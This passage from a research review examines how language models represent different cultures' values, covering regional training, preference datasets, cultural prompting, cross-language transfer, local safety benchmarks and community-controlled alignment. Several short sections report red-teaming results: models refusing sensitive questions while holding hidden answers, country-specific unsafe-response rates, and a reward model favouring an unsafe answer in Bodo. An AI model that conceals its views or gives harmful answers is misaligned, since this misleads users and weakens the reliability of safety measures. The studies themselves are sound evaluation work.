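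A test of community control would need at least three models with the same base, the same training method and the same amount of text in a language such as Hula. For the first, a company would translate English examples into Hula. For the second, Hula speakers would write the text, but the company would decide what to include and which responses to reward. For the third, the same speakers would write the text and make those decisions. Comparing the first two models would show what local writing adds, and comparing the second and third would show what community control adds.

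Even this experiment would capture only part of the effect of community control. Te Hiku's specialists held back a speech recogniser that misspelled words spoken with their region's pronunciation. Their decision changed which model people could use, but a survey of the model's values would not have detected it.

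## What changes a model's values, and what does not?

None of the six Indian models clearly leaned towards Indian opinion, although their developers had trained them on Indian-language text. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the training data is the reason, but they did not test this. Almost all of the models learned to answer requests from examples translated from English, or from collections far too small to outweigh the mostly Western text that the base model had already seen. Their hypothesis also combines two explanations that predict different things, Western opinions carried over in translation and Western opinions inherited from the base model.

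### Translation and inheritance

Machine translation changes the language of an example but keeps its advice. If an English example encourages a 25-year-old to move out and live independently, so does the Hindi version. Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra were all trained on translated data. Their training data included only a limited amount of original Hindi text, such as a set of about 6,000 how-to articles.

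Avoiding translation is probably not enough to stop a model leaning towards American opinion. If translation were the main cause, these three models should lean furthest in that direction, but on the Pew questions only Nanda clearly leaned that way. Airavata and Gajendra were close to neutral, perhaps only because they spread their answers widely. Sarvam-M and Krutrim-2 also leaned towards American opinion, as did Cohere's Aya model, which learned from a sizeable body of genuinely multilingual text.

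Regional training changed the models' answers, in some cases a lot. All four models with a known base moved closer to Indian opinion, but they also moved closer to American opinion, so nothing in the new data pushed them specifically towards India. The inheritance explanation is that a base model absorbs its values in pre-training and that a little local training can't shift them. Sarvam-M fits this, since its tilt was about the same as its base model's, but the changes in the models' answers do not.

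Krutrim-2's values are hard to explain by inheritance from a base model. If an Indian company really did pre-train it from scratch, it had no foreign base model to inherit from, yet it leaned strongly towards American opinion. That premise may be wrong, because Agarwal and colleagues say only that the model "seems" to have been trained from scratch. Alternatively, Krutrim-2 may have picked up these values from its training text. Like the Chinese companies, its developer may well have relied on English-language web text and the output of American models. If so, a model's values would depend on the text it learns from, not on whose model it started as, and pre-training a model at home, at great expense, would not by itself give a country a model with local values.

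### More local text, or local preferences?

*CARE* partially tests what local text can do by comparing the effect of further training on Japanese text with the effect of training on Japanese speakers' preferences. The researchers assembled 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and collected answers from nine models. Native speakers ranked the answers and rated each from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness, producing 31,700 rated responses. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to make a model favour the highest-rated answer to each training question over the lowest-rated one. They kept 150 questions per culture for testing, and GPT-4o scored the test answers from 1 to 10 by comparing them with answers written by people.

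| Model | Chinese questions | Arabic questions | Japanese questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

The comparison with general preference data is encouraging for small communities. The researchers also trained the models on existing datasets about helpfulness and honesty, and the models trained on CARE did better in 26 of 28 comparisons. The researchers describe the existing datasets as 3 to 17 times larger than CARE. This matches their counts for Arabic (about 2,000 pairs against CARE's 644) and for the largest Japanese set (12,900 against 757), but not for Chinese, where the existing sets ranged from about a quarter smaller than CARE's 1,513 pairs to about a third larger.

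CARE concludes that preference training strengthens models that already know a culture and does little for those that don't. Mistral-7B's results support this, since it barely improved on Chinese or Japanese questions. Llama3.1-8B's results don't, because it started almost as low as Mistral on Chinese questions but gained 1.1 points, the largest improvement in the table. Llama may have known more about China than its first answers showed. If so, the useful distinction is between a model that lacks knowledge and one that has it but uses it badly, and the starting score can't be used to separate the two.

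The Japanese experiment is more informative about missing knowledge. The Swallow models are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral trained further on Japanese text and then on Japanese instructions. CARE applied its preference training to models with and without this Japanese training.

| Starting model | Original | Preferences only | Japanese text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
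| Gemma2-9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

Training on Japanese text added between one and three points, and training on preferences added at most half a point. With both, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly higher than the original 70-billion-parameter Llama, which got 5.82. So a community that wants a model to know its festivals and proverbs would do better to collect text before preferences, if it can afford the training.

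This is good evidence about knowledge but weak evidence about values. The researchers left out controversial subjects, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, because people's views on them differ. Even the "opinion" questions have nearly factual answers. One asks whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and a good answer explains that some do and many don't. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters supplied most of the ratings. A second group rated 75 questions per culture and agreed closely with the first, but it is easy for raters to agree when divisive questions have been left out.

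The automatic scoring also needs some caution. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native annotators. But *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) tested five newer models as judges of answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, and all five were worse at grading culture than language. They had the most trouble when a grading rule depended on native speakers' tacit knowledge. Only one person graded each answer for comparison, so some of the apparent errors may be that person's.

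### What later training adds and removes

A model might learn about a culture in pre-training, then lose that knowledge or stop expressing it as the developer trains it to be an assistant. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the training data. They used a language model to label whether each of 5.6 million examples from widely used datasets contained cultural content, such as customs, holidays, food or political opinions.

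| Stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | CulturaX | 65% |
| Fine-tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference training | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues call this a funnel, although the share rises again between fine-tuning and preference training. Much of the fall comes from the choice of subjects. Mathematics, which has little cultural content, makes up 42% of the fine-tuning examples they labelled and 89% of the reasoning examples. But the share also falls within subjects. In the arts and humanities, it goes from 88% in pre-training to 49% in fine-tuning and 36% in preference training.

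The drop is probably smaller than it looks. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole web pages from the pre-training data but only the user's request from the later stages, and a long page is more likely to mention something cultural, such as a festival. They also took 10,000 pages from each language other than English, so small languages influence the 65% far more than they would a real training run. The definition of culture matters even more. Sahu and colleagues counted 68% of the original requests in the Aya dataset as cultural, whereas CARE kept only 3% of Aya's Arabic pairs.

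Counting cultural content is also a poor way to find out where a model's values come from. This scheme counts a request to translate a fantasy story into Brazilian Portuguese as cultural. It might not count "How should I ask my boss for a raise?", even though an answer that recommends being direct teaches a model something about hierarchy. Later training could strongly affect values while containing almost nothing that the scheme counts as cultural, because it teaches the model what good advice sounds like.

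Safety training is the clearest example of a later stage that changes what a model will express. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, put 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. They paid special attention to 29 questions on subjects that safety training tends to target, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and gender equality. When a model refused to answer, they used the probabilities it gave each answer option at that moment to infer its hidden answer, then compared that answer with the survey results.

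The score is 1 when a model's answer equals a country's average and 0 when it is as far away as the scale allows. On the sensitive questions, the answers models gave scored 0.690 and those they withheld scored 0.718. The difference is small, about 0.08 of a point on a four-point scale, but the withheld answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models that had been through this kind of training. The researchers could follow one family of models through successive training stages. The refusal rate of its 32-billion-parameter model rose from 9% to 19% to 36%, while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose slightly and then stayed the same. The later training seems to have taught this model to withhold some opinions without removing them.

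This explains only some of the mismatch, since only 11 of the 29 questions fit the pattern of withheld knowledge. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily, but their answers differed from the survey results. When the researchers widened the set to 222 questions that language models had rated as sensitive, the average advantage of withheld answers disappeared. The withholding may also be deliberate. If most people in a country disapprove of homosexuality, a developer may want the model to decline to express that view as its own, even though the model then fails at distributional pluralism. Zahraei and colleagues say that deciding what the filter should protect is not a technical question.

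### Turning a survey into preferences

In *PLURAL*, published in July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues tried to change a model's values directly. They used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and holds answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. It records what representative samples of people think is right, which annotators rarely provide. But preference training needs pairs of responses, and the survey contains only answers chosen from fixed options.

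The researchers first sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern what people ought to do, dropping those about personal habits or how the world is. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the population by sex, age and education. For each respondent and each group of questions, a language model used the person's demographic details and answers to write several everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma came with one response that fitted the person's answers and another that took a plausible contrasting view. A second step expanded both responses into the sort of reply a chatbot would give. Three models from different companies shared the writing, all in English, and produced about 500,000 examples, or roughly 25,000 per country.

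To check whether the synthetic responses kept the survey's information, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% using the synthetic responses, compared with 20% for random guessing.

They then took Llama 3.1 8B and trained a separate version for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The test came from a different survey, GLOBE, which scores societies on nine dimensions such as assertiveness and acceptance of unequal power. Each model answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini placed every answer on a scale from 1 to 7. A model's error is its average distance from the country's profile:

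error = (1/9) × Σ |model's mean score − country's score|, summed over the nine dimensions

Compared with the original Llama, the error fell by 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, and the other three countries fell in between. Training on Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, which contains choices by real people, helped moderately for India but not for Brazil. The survey answers themselves also seem to matter. Training on an Indian dataset that the researchers generated from invented personas reduced the error by 7.0%, while training on the same amount of PLURAL data reduced it by 18.1%.

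People noticed the difference too, at least in India and Japan. The researchers showed pairs of answers to 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Evaluators chose the PLURAL model's answer over the original Llama's with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not statistically distinguishable from an even split. These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most.

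PLURAL succeeded where regional training mostly failed, and the way its data was built is a likely reason. Each dilemma has two responses that differ mainly in which value they put first. If respondents in a country usually put family before leisure, thousands of pairs reward the response that does the same, and training makes such responses more likely. A translated instruction dataset has one good answer per request and no rejected alternative, so it doesn't push the model toward particular values in the same way. Local text has a similar limitation, because it may teach a model what people in a country argue about but not which side to take.

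The method needs no community, which is both its attraction and its main weakness. The respondents answered a social scientist's questionnaire. They did not choose the dilemmas or read the responses that a language model wrote on their behalf, and they had no way to object to a model trained on those responses. The recruitment site, Prolific, did not have enough people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to judge the finished models. The data also does not include any limits that a community might want on its use. Yao and colleagues found that a person's questionnaire answers hardly predict which value they rank higher in a concrete case. This finding applies directly to PLURAL, which generates its concrete cases from the questionnaire.

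Survey answers include objectionable views. If a respondent told the interviewer that bribery is justifiable, or that men have more right to a job than women, the dataset contains arguments for that position. The researchers say they kept such answers on purpose and leave it to others to decide what to do with them. Gender equality was the one dimension where training on the dataset hardly changed the models on average. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama's existing safety training may have limited the change.

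### Telling a model which country to answer for

Cultural prompting takes very little work by comparison, since a developer only has to add a line such as "You are an average person in India." It is good at changing the surface details of an answer. In the *Fluent but Foreign* writing study, Agarwal and colleagues gave some participants a version of Sarvam-M with a prompt identifying the user as Indian. All its first suggestions of foods, festivals and public figures were Indian, up from 8% for foods and public figures. But the descriptions stayed generic or exotic, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story", and the finished essays were no closer to unassisted Indian writing than those written with the ordinary Sarvam-M.

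Naming the country has a smaller and less dependable effect on values. It moved the global models about 20% closer to India on the cultural map, but the Indian models only 6%. On the Pew questions, it shifted the Indian models' tilt by 0.02 on a scale from −1 (copying American opinion) to 1 (copying Indian opinion). In the PLURAL experiment, telling Llama where the user came from cut the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Giving it the country's actual scores on all nine dimensions, which is close to giving it the answers, often brought no improvement over the plain model. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might make better use of the same information.

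Writing the prompt in the local language helps models answer questions about cultural facts but makes their answers about values less accurate. CARE found that models answered cultural questions better in Chinese, Arabic or Japanese than in English, especially questions about proverbs and slang. The advantage was smaller for daily customs, and web searches about them worked better in English, probably because locals seldom write down what everyone around them knows. Zahraei and colleagues found that switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish moved nearly every model's answers further from the survey results, including those of models built specially for Arabic. The average shift was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. They can't tell whether the models understood the culture less well in those languages or just understood the languages less well.

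### What training towards one group does to the others

Training a model on one country's preferences might make it worse at representing anyone else's. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) tested this by asking models to answer as people from different cultures, before and after fine-tuning on cultural data. In every model tested, fine-tuning brought the answers closer to the matching human groups' answers, but it also made the answers for different cultures more alike. The paper suggests that the training compresses many sets of values into a few directions inside the model, and that minority cultures lose the most.

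PLURAL's country models show the same thing. The five countries' real profiles are far apart, but the five trained models clustered together and kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. Training models to imitate the preferred responses, instead of learning from pairs, preserved 30% of it. Some of the 27.7% improvement for India may therefore come from a shift that all five models share, away from Llama's defaults and towards values that are common outside the West. Scoring the Indian model against Malaysia's profile would be a simple test. If it did almost as well as the Malaysian model, the training would have made Llama less American without making it particularly Indian.

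Ordinary preference training may have a similar effect inside a model. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, fed models pairs of responses from preference datasets and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. They then measured the distance between the average activations for preferred and for rejected responses. For pairs from the standard datasets that developers use, the two averages already differed after pre-training, and later training moved them up to 40% further apart. For pairs from PRISM, whose participants came from many countries, later training moved the averages closer together, sometimes until the difference disappeared.

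They infer that a model aligned to mainstream preferences is a poor judge of other people's preferences. This matters because many projects, including PLURAL and the Swiss charter, use such a model as a judge. The evidence is still limited. They illustrate the PRISM result with a model of only one billion parameters, and a model may still distinguish the responses in other ways when their two averages move closer together. PRISM's ratings also depended more on helpfulness and accuracy than on values, so the lost distinction may not be cultural.

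Galatolo and Beloucif's proposed remedy would suit a community with few annotators. People label up to 500 pairs of responses, and a very simple classifier learns to predict their choices from the model's activations. The classifier then labels 50,000 more pairs for training, so people make only about 1% of the judgements. This worked better than training directly on the same 500 labels. However, the experiments used standard English datasets, and in one comparison the classifier was right only about 58–75% of the time.

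### Do English preferences work in other languages?

Developers have far more preference data in English than in any other language, so it would help them if training on English data also changed how models behave in other languages. *Pak3H* (Hashmat, Naseem and Raza, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 that found this effect. In one, training on English preferences improved a model's responses in 23 languages. In the other, it made models less toxic in 17 languages, with one model's rate of toxic output falling from 46.8% to 3.9%.

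Both results concern qualities that people in most places want, and neither study tested whether the improved answers suited each language's speakers. If training in English carries over to Urdu, the preferences of English-speaking annotators also carry over, including those that Urdu speakers don't share.

Hashmat and colleagues looked at Urdu, which has over 230 million speakers. Six Pakistani students sorted the questions in three English test sets. Most worked in direct translation, but some assumed a Western setting, so the students rewrote those with Pakistani names, laws and institutions. The researchers then measured helpfulness by having GPT-4o-mini judge whether each model's answer was better than a reference answer in the same language.

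| Model | Wins on directly translated questions (English → Urdu) | Wins on questions adapted to Pakistan (English → Urdu) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% → 13.5% | 17.3% → 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.2% → 30.1% | 28.5% → 19.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.4% → 37.5% | 36.2% → 22.1% |

All three models did worse in Urdu, and the drop was larger on the adapted questions, most of all for Llama. GPT-4o-mini's share of truthful answers fell from 88% to 74% on a separate honesty test.

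Hashmat and colleagues attribute the gap between languages to English-centred alignment, but they didn't train any models, so their results don't establish the cause. A model that wrote poor Urdu or knew little about Pakistani law would produce the same results even if its preference training had carried over well. Their harmlessness test is even harder to interpret. An automatic classifier flagged 74% of responses as unsafe in English and 89% in Urdu, but it appears to have rated responses already in the original dataset and their Urdu versions. If so, the figures don't measure how safely any current model behaves.

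Reward models give clearer evidence, because a researcher can check whether they still score the better response higher after translation. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) translated three English preference datasets into several Indian languages and tested two reward models. In Bodo, Santali and Manipuri, the models' accuracy was usually close to the 50% expected from guessing. On one safety dataset, the larger model picked the better response 54% of the time in Bodo, 48% in Manipuri and 44% in Santali, compared with 63% in Odia, which has more text online. For one question, about how to hotwire a car, the reward model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi but the unsafe one higher in Bodo.

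A developer who used such a reward model to train a Bodo chatbot would reward responses almost at random. Ghosal and colleagues raised the reward model's accuracy in Santali from 44% to 68% by showing it suitable examples from related, better-resourced languages such as Hindi. This helps the model recognise preferences that English speakers recorded, but because all the test data was translated, the experiment doesn't show what Santali speakers would have preferred.

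English preference training therefore seems to carry over to another language to the extent that the model can read it, and models have limited ability to read the smallest languages.

### Local and global harms

Safety is the area where developers have most often assumed that one standard fits everyone. Cohere questioned this in 2024 with a red-teaming study, in which people deliberately tried to get harmful responses from a model. According to *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), they wrote harmful requests in eight languages and labelled each one "global" if the harm would be recognised anywhere, or "local" if it would be recognised only in a particular place. Later benchmarks are more locally specific. JailNewsBench, for example, tests whether models will write fake news tailored to 34 regions.

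XL-SafetyBench has 5,500 test cases for ten countries, including France, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some are requests that a model should refuse, many of them tied to local institutions. In South Korea, for example, tenants often pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent, and fraudsters exploit this. Translating an English list of scams would not produce a request about this kind of fraud.

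The other part tests whether a model will point out, without being asked, a local problem that the user has not mentioned. Each case is an innocent request that contains a sensitive detail, such as a plan to give chrysanthemums in France, where they are associated with death, or to write name tags in red ink in South Korea. This test is more demanding than a quiz about customs, and closer to what a visitor or a new employee would need.

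Choi and colleagues tested ten leading global models and 27 local ones. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests were not always good at noticing cultural problems, so a developer can't infer one from the other. Protection also varied by country. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 34% of the adversarial requests written for Türkiye and 64% of those written for the Emirates. The requests differed between countries, so some of the difference may be because one set was harder.

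Several of the local models gave few unsafe responses. Choi and colleagues counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from real refusals, and found that the models with the fewest unsafe responses tended to give the most irrelevant or incoherent replies (a correlation of −0.81). Many of these models had not recognised the danger and had just failed to answer the question. A government that compared only the rates of unsafe responses might conclude that its national model was safer than a foreign one, but the apparent advantage would shrink as the model became more fluent.

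Deciding what counts as a local harm is a decision about values. Language models searched the web and proposed sensitivities for each country, then two native speakers ranked them and discarded any they thought invalid. A quarter of the final list concerns legal risks, which can include breaking laws against blasphemy or insulting a monarch. A tourist would want a warning about such a law. A local journalist who opposes the law might also want the warning, but wouldn't want the model to treat the law as good manners and soften their article.

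## What should developers of global models do differently?

The journalist and the tourist may well be using the same model, so its developer has to decide how it treats a blasphemy law. The largest developers make most of these decisions themselves and write them into a charter. Some have also started asking the public, but the companies still decide what to do with the answers.

### What developers do now

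OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. An OpenAI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

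The 80% figure is weak evidence of public support for the Model Spec. All participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. They never reviewed the Model Spec, so the ranking model had to interpret it. OpenAI had already trained that model on data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched participants' rankings almost as often without the Model Spec. OpenAI also looked for preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

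*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same participants' answers to examine why they preferred some responses. Participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own, which produced about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some people wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the Islamic context or a discussion of men's power over women. The full dataset keeps all these criteria, but a shorter version keeps only up to four compatible ones per prompt. For this prompt, the shorter version requires a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but leaves out the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views in the group.

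OpenAI also adapts its global model to individual countries. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. Localised versions may change the language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts". If local law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lets localisation override only "guidelines", the defaults that are easiest to change, except where the law requires more.

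*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that Anthropic replaced its charter in January 2026 with a 79-page document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. The new charter does not specify how Claude's values should vary between languages, but they do vary. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) used Claude to label the values expressed in 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Claude expressed more warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and more rigour in English and Russian, even after the researchers allowed for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might therefore get different impressions of how good it is. Anthropic says it did not deliberately choose these differences and does not yet know which of them users want.

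Researchers at Meta led work on the Community Alignment dataset, and Google's charity, Google.org, helps run the LINGUA Africa grants. The dataset records individuals' preferences and the grants pay for other organisations' projects, so neither gives a community a say in how Meta's or Google's own models behave.

### Claude's answers compared with 90 countries

A long charter can still reflect a narrow set of values. In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to answer 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree strongly. Its answers correlated best with the average answers in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Pakistan and Libya were at the bottom, below 0.3. On 31 of the 47 questions that Claude answered more than once, its answers fell outside the range of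 the 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02.

Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds. That is true, but it makes them sound more extreme than they are, because a national average can only reach 10 if everybody answers 10. Plenty of individual Danes or Germans probably answer as Claude did, while others bring the average down. Claude was unusually consistent, though, giving the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions, so it could not match the spread of opinion in any country.

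Pourdavood also rewrote each question as a request for advice. In one, a parent's teenage son has come out as gay, and the grandparents want the parent to tell him it is wrong. Claude received each request once without a country and once from each of 12 countries. Adding the country changed the position implied by the advice in a quarter of comparisons, and 60% of those changes were towards the country's survey average. Claude explicitly deferred to the user's culture or personal values in only 3.5% of responses, and it gave firm advice in 80% of those on gender and family. Claude also rated the advice, but a human coder who checked 40 responses nearly always agreed with its ratings.

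These results don't show that the charter caused Claude's values, because there was no version of Claude without a charter to compare, and the model predates the 2026 charter. Anthropic may also want Claude to give consistent advice across countries. Someone who thinks gay teenagers deserve support everywhere would object if Claude advised their parents differently in Lagos than in Stockholm.

### Five options

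Developers could give communities more influence in at least five ways. The options can be combined, and they differ most in who has the final say.

| Option | Form of pluralism it serves | Main cost | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay communities for preference data | Steerable or distributional, if the developer keeps groups separate | Annotators' and reviewers' time | The developer |
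| Make a version for each community | Mostly steerable | Testing and updating every version | Whoever runs the model |
| Let communities write charters | Overton on disputed points, steerable otherwise | Long deliberation and regular revision | The community over the text, the developer over the training |
| Let communities own test sets | Whichever form the community tests for | A small permanent staff | The community over the test, the developer over the release |
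| Agree on permitted uses | None directly | Lawyers, audits and data the developer can't use | The community, until training starts |

#### Paying for preference data

If ten speakers of a language each compared 1,000 pairs of responses, at three minutes a pair, the work would take 500 hours. At the rates paid for Community Alignment, $28 to $90 an hour, it would cost between $14,000 and $45,000, plus recruitment and review. A large developer could easily afford this for many languages.

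Payment doesn't guarantee that the data shows what people think. Peter and Devlin warn that annotators with heavy workloads and strict quality rules tend to give the answers they think the client wants. Even honest answers may have no effect if the developer pools them with everyone else's, since ordinary preference training can erase a small group's preferences. To avoid this, the developer would need to keep the community's data separate and train a reward model or a version of the model on it.

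Written criteria like those in *CoVal* would make it easier for a community to hold the developer to account. Its members can read a criterion such as "mention the religious context" and check whether the finished model follows it, which is much harder to do with thousands of votes. However, criteria also simplify people's preferences. In Hitzig and colleagues' follow-up study, scores based on the criteria matched the group's ranking for about 75% of pairs of new responses, but matched an individual's choice only slightly more than 60% of the time.

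#### A version for each community

A developer can train an adapter for each community instead of a whole new model. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's responses while the base model stays the same. The same computers can hold many adapters and load the right one for each request.

Testing and maintaining adapters will probably cost developers more than training them. Every adapter needs safety tests in the community's language, and the developer may have to retrain it whenever the base model changes. A developer with 100 communities and four base models a year would need 400 rounds of testing. An adapter can also fail to make the model distinctive, as in the PLURAL experiment, where the five country versions ended up resembling one another.

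If the adapter runs on the company's servers, the company can change or withdraw it. A community that has its own copy of the adapter and an open base model can keep using both, but it has to pay for the computers and fix faults itself.

#### Charters written by communities

*Living constitutions* proposes that the committee writing a charter mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the text doesn't hide disagreement. The method was designed for national models, with Denmark as the example, but a global developer could use it to add a community's own chapter to a common charter.

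Suppose a community agrees that a chatbot should speak respectfully about elders, but the generations disagree about whether it should advise adult children to obey them. The provision on respect would be settled and the one on obedience contested. A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement persists after informed discussion, comes from a recognisable group and concerns values, not facts. The charter would print both positions with equal standing and record who proposed each and why. The same committee has to draft both, because otherwise the minority's text might be worse written. A provision can also be underdetermined, which means it deliberately leaves open a question such as which country's privacy law applies to a user abroad.

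The proposal leaves the developer a lot of power, because the charter does not determine how the model handles a contested provision. The model could explain both positions, follow the majority's and offer the other as a setting, or pass the question to a person. A developer that always chose the majority's position as the default would comply with the charter, and most users might never see the alternative.

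A hostile group might also take over the process. *Living constitutions* tested this in a computer simulation. The charter stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people with good intentions held 75% of the committee's seats. That condition is demanding, and the simulation can't show how to meet it. Somebody also has to choose the first committee before there is an agreed procedure for doing so.

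#### Tests that communities own

In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that local charities, universities and civil-society groups maintain small, regularly updated collections of prompts, examples and norms. The community would decide what goes into the collection and who may use it. If the Hula had such a collection, a company that wanted to advertise a Hula chatbot could ask them to test the chatbot with it. They could publish the score and describe the main faults without revealing the prompts, so the company couldn't train its model to pass.

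Keeping the questions secret is hard because anyone who sends a prompt to a company's server shows it to the company. The community would need either a binding promise that the company won't store the prompts or train on them, or a copy of the model to run on its own computers. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair, though an independent reviewer could read them in confidence.

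A small test gives only a rough score. If a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the test may not distinguish a slightly improved model from the old one. But a community doesn't need a precise score to show that a model gives dangerous advice about a local medicine. A small test is probably the best option to start with, because it costs little and can show whether the other options worked.

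#### Agreements on permitted use

An agreement can set limits on use, as Te Hiku's stewardship licence does. An agreement for a global model would also need to specify which models may learn from the data, whether the company may sell those models to the police, who can check, and what happens when the agreement ends. OpenAI already promises not to let its models enable mass surveillance, which resembles one of Te Hiku's conditions. But OpenAI can change that promise on its own, which it could not do with a contract.

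The main weakness is that consent is hard to withdraw after training. A company can delete a recording, but it can't reliably remove what a model learned from it without retraining. The company could use the community's data only to train a separate adapter, and delete the adapter when the agreement ended. But the global model would then learn nothing from the data, so the company would have less reason to pay for it.

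### When a workshop and a survey disagree

*Fluent but Foreign* also proposes testing models in two ways before release, an approach Agarwal and colleagues call "thick × wide" evaluation. In the thick part, a small group of community members evaluates the model in depth by using it for real tasks and explaining what seems wrong. This can show what an answer would mean to the person who receives it. The wide part compares the model's answers with a nationally representative survey, which shows how common an opinion is.

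Here is an invented example where they disagree. A company wants to replace its model in a country where 90% of people speak the majority language and 10% speak a minority language. The survey question is whether an unmarried woman should take a job in another city if her parents object. The company asks its current model and the replacement this question many times in each language.

| Share saying she should go | Survey | Current model | New model |
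|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-language speakers | 57% | 95% | 66% |
| Minority-language speakers | 85% | 95% | 20% |
| Whole country | 60% | 95% | 61% |

On the national figure, the new model is wrong by one percentage point and the current model by 35. But when 30 speakers of the minority language try both models in a workshop, they complain that the new one keeps telling women to stay at home. The middle row confirms this, with the error for these speakers rising from 10 points under the current model to 65 under the new one.

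The company would see that row only if it broke down the survey by language and tested the models in both languages. A survey of 1,500 people would include about 150 minority-language speakers, which is enough for a rough comparison. If the minority were 1% of the population, the survey would include about 15 speakers, and the workshop might be the only useful evidence. Workshop participants might also find the cause, for example by recognising the style of the religious pamphlets that made up most of the training text in their language.

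The company could release the new model in the majority language and keep the current one in the minority language until it had fixed the problem. If it looked only at the national figure, it would release the new model to everyone.

The survey can also be the better guide. Suppose the 30 participants were mostly elders the organisers already knew, and they preferred the new model's advice. The survey would show that 85% of the language's speakers disagreed with them, and the company should recruit a broader group before releasing anything. It should decide in advance what to do if the two tests disagree, so that it doesn't choose whichever result favours a release.

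Neither test shows what the model should say. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) points out that the World Values Survey represents a country's mainstream views, not all of them. People who think a daughter should obey her parents may also want a chatbot to help her think the decision through. Even if the new model matched the survey perfectly in both languages, it would still tell some women to go and others to stay, more or less at random.

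### Consultation without power

Critics of public input argue that it usually gives people no power over the model. Peter and Devlin examined several projects that collected preferences or principles from the public, including PRISM and Anthropic's exercise with 1,000 Americans, and classed all of them as consultation. They cite the term "participation-washing" for projects that look inclusive but use cheap or free labour and give communities no real influence. Petti and colleagues note that most participatory AI projects inform or consult people instead of sharing control with them, partly because doing so is slow and expensive.

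A company may have information that participants lack, and it is responsible for the harm its product does. OpenAI's participants, for example, ranked responses to specific prompts without necessarily considering wider risks, such as whether a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate millions of voters. These are good reasons not to adopt every popular proposal automatically, but they don't explain why participants couldn't see the same information and deliberate about it. OpenAI did not show them the final proposals either, which it acknowledges may not match what they meant.

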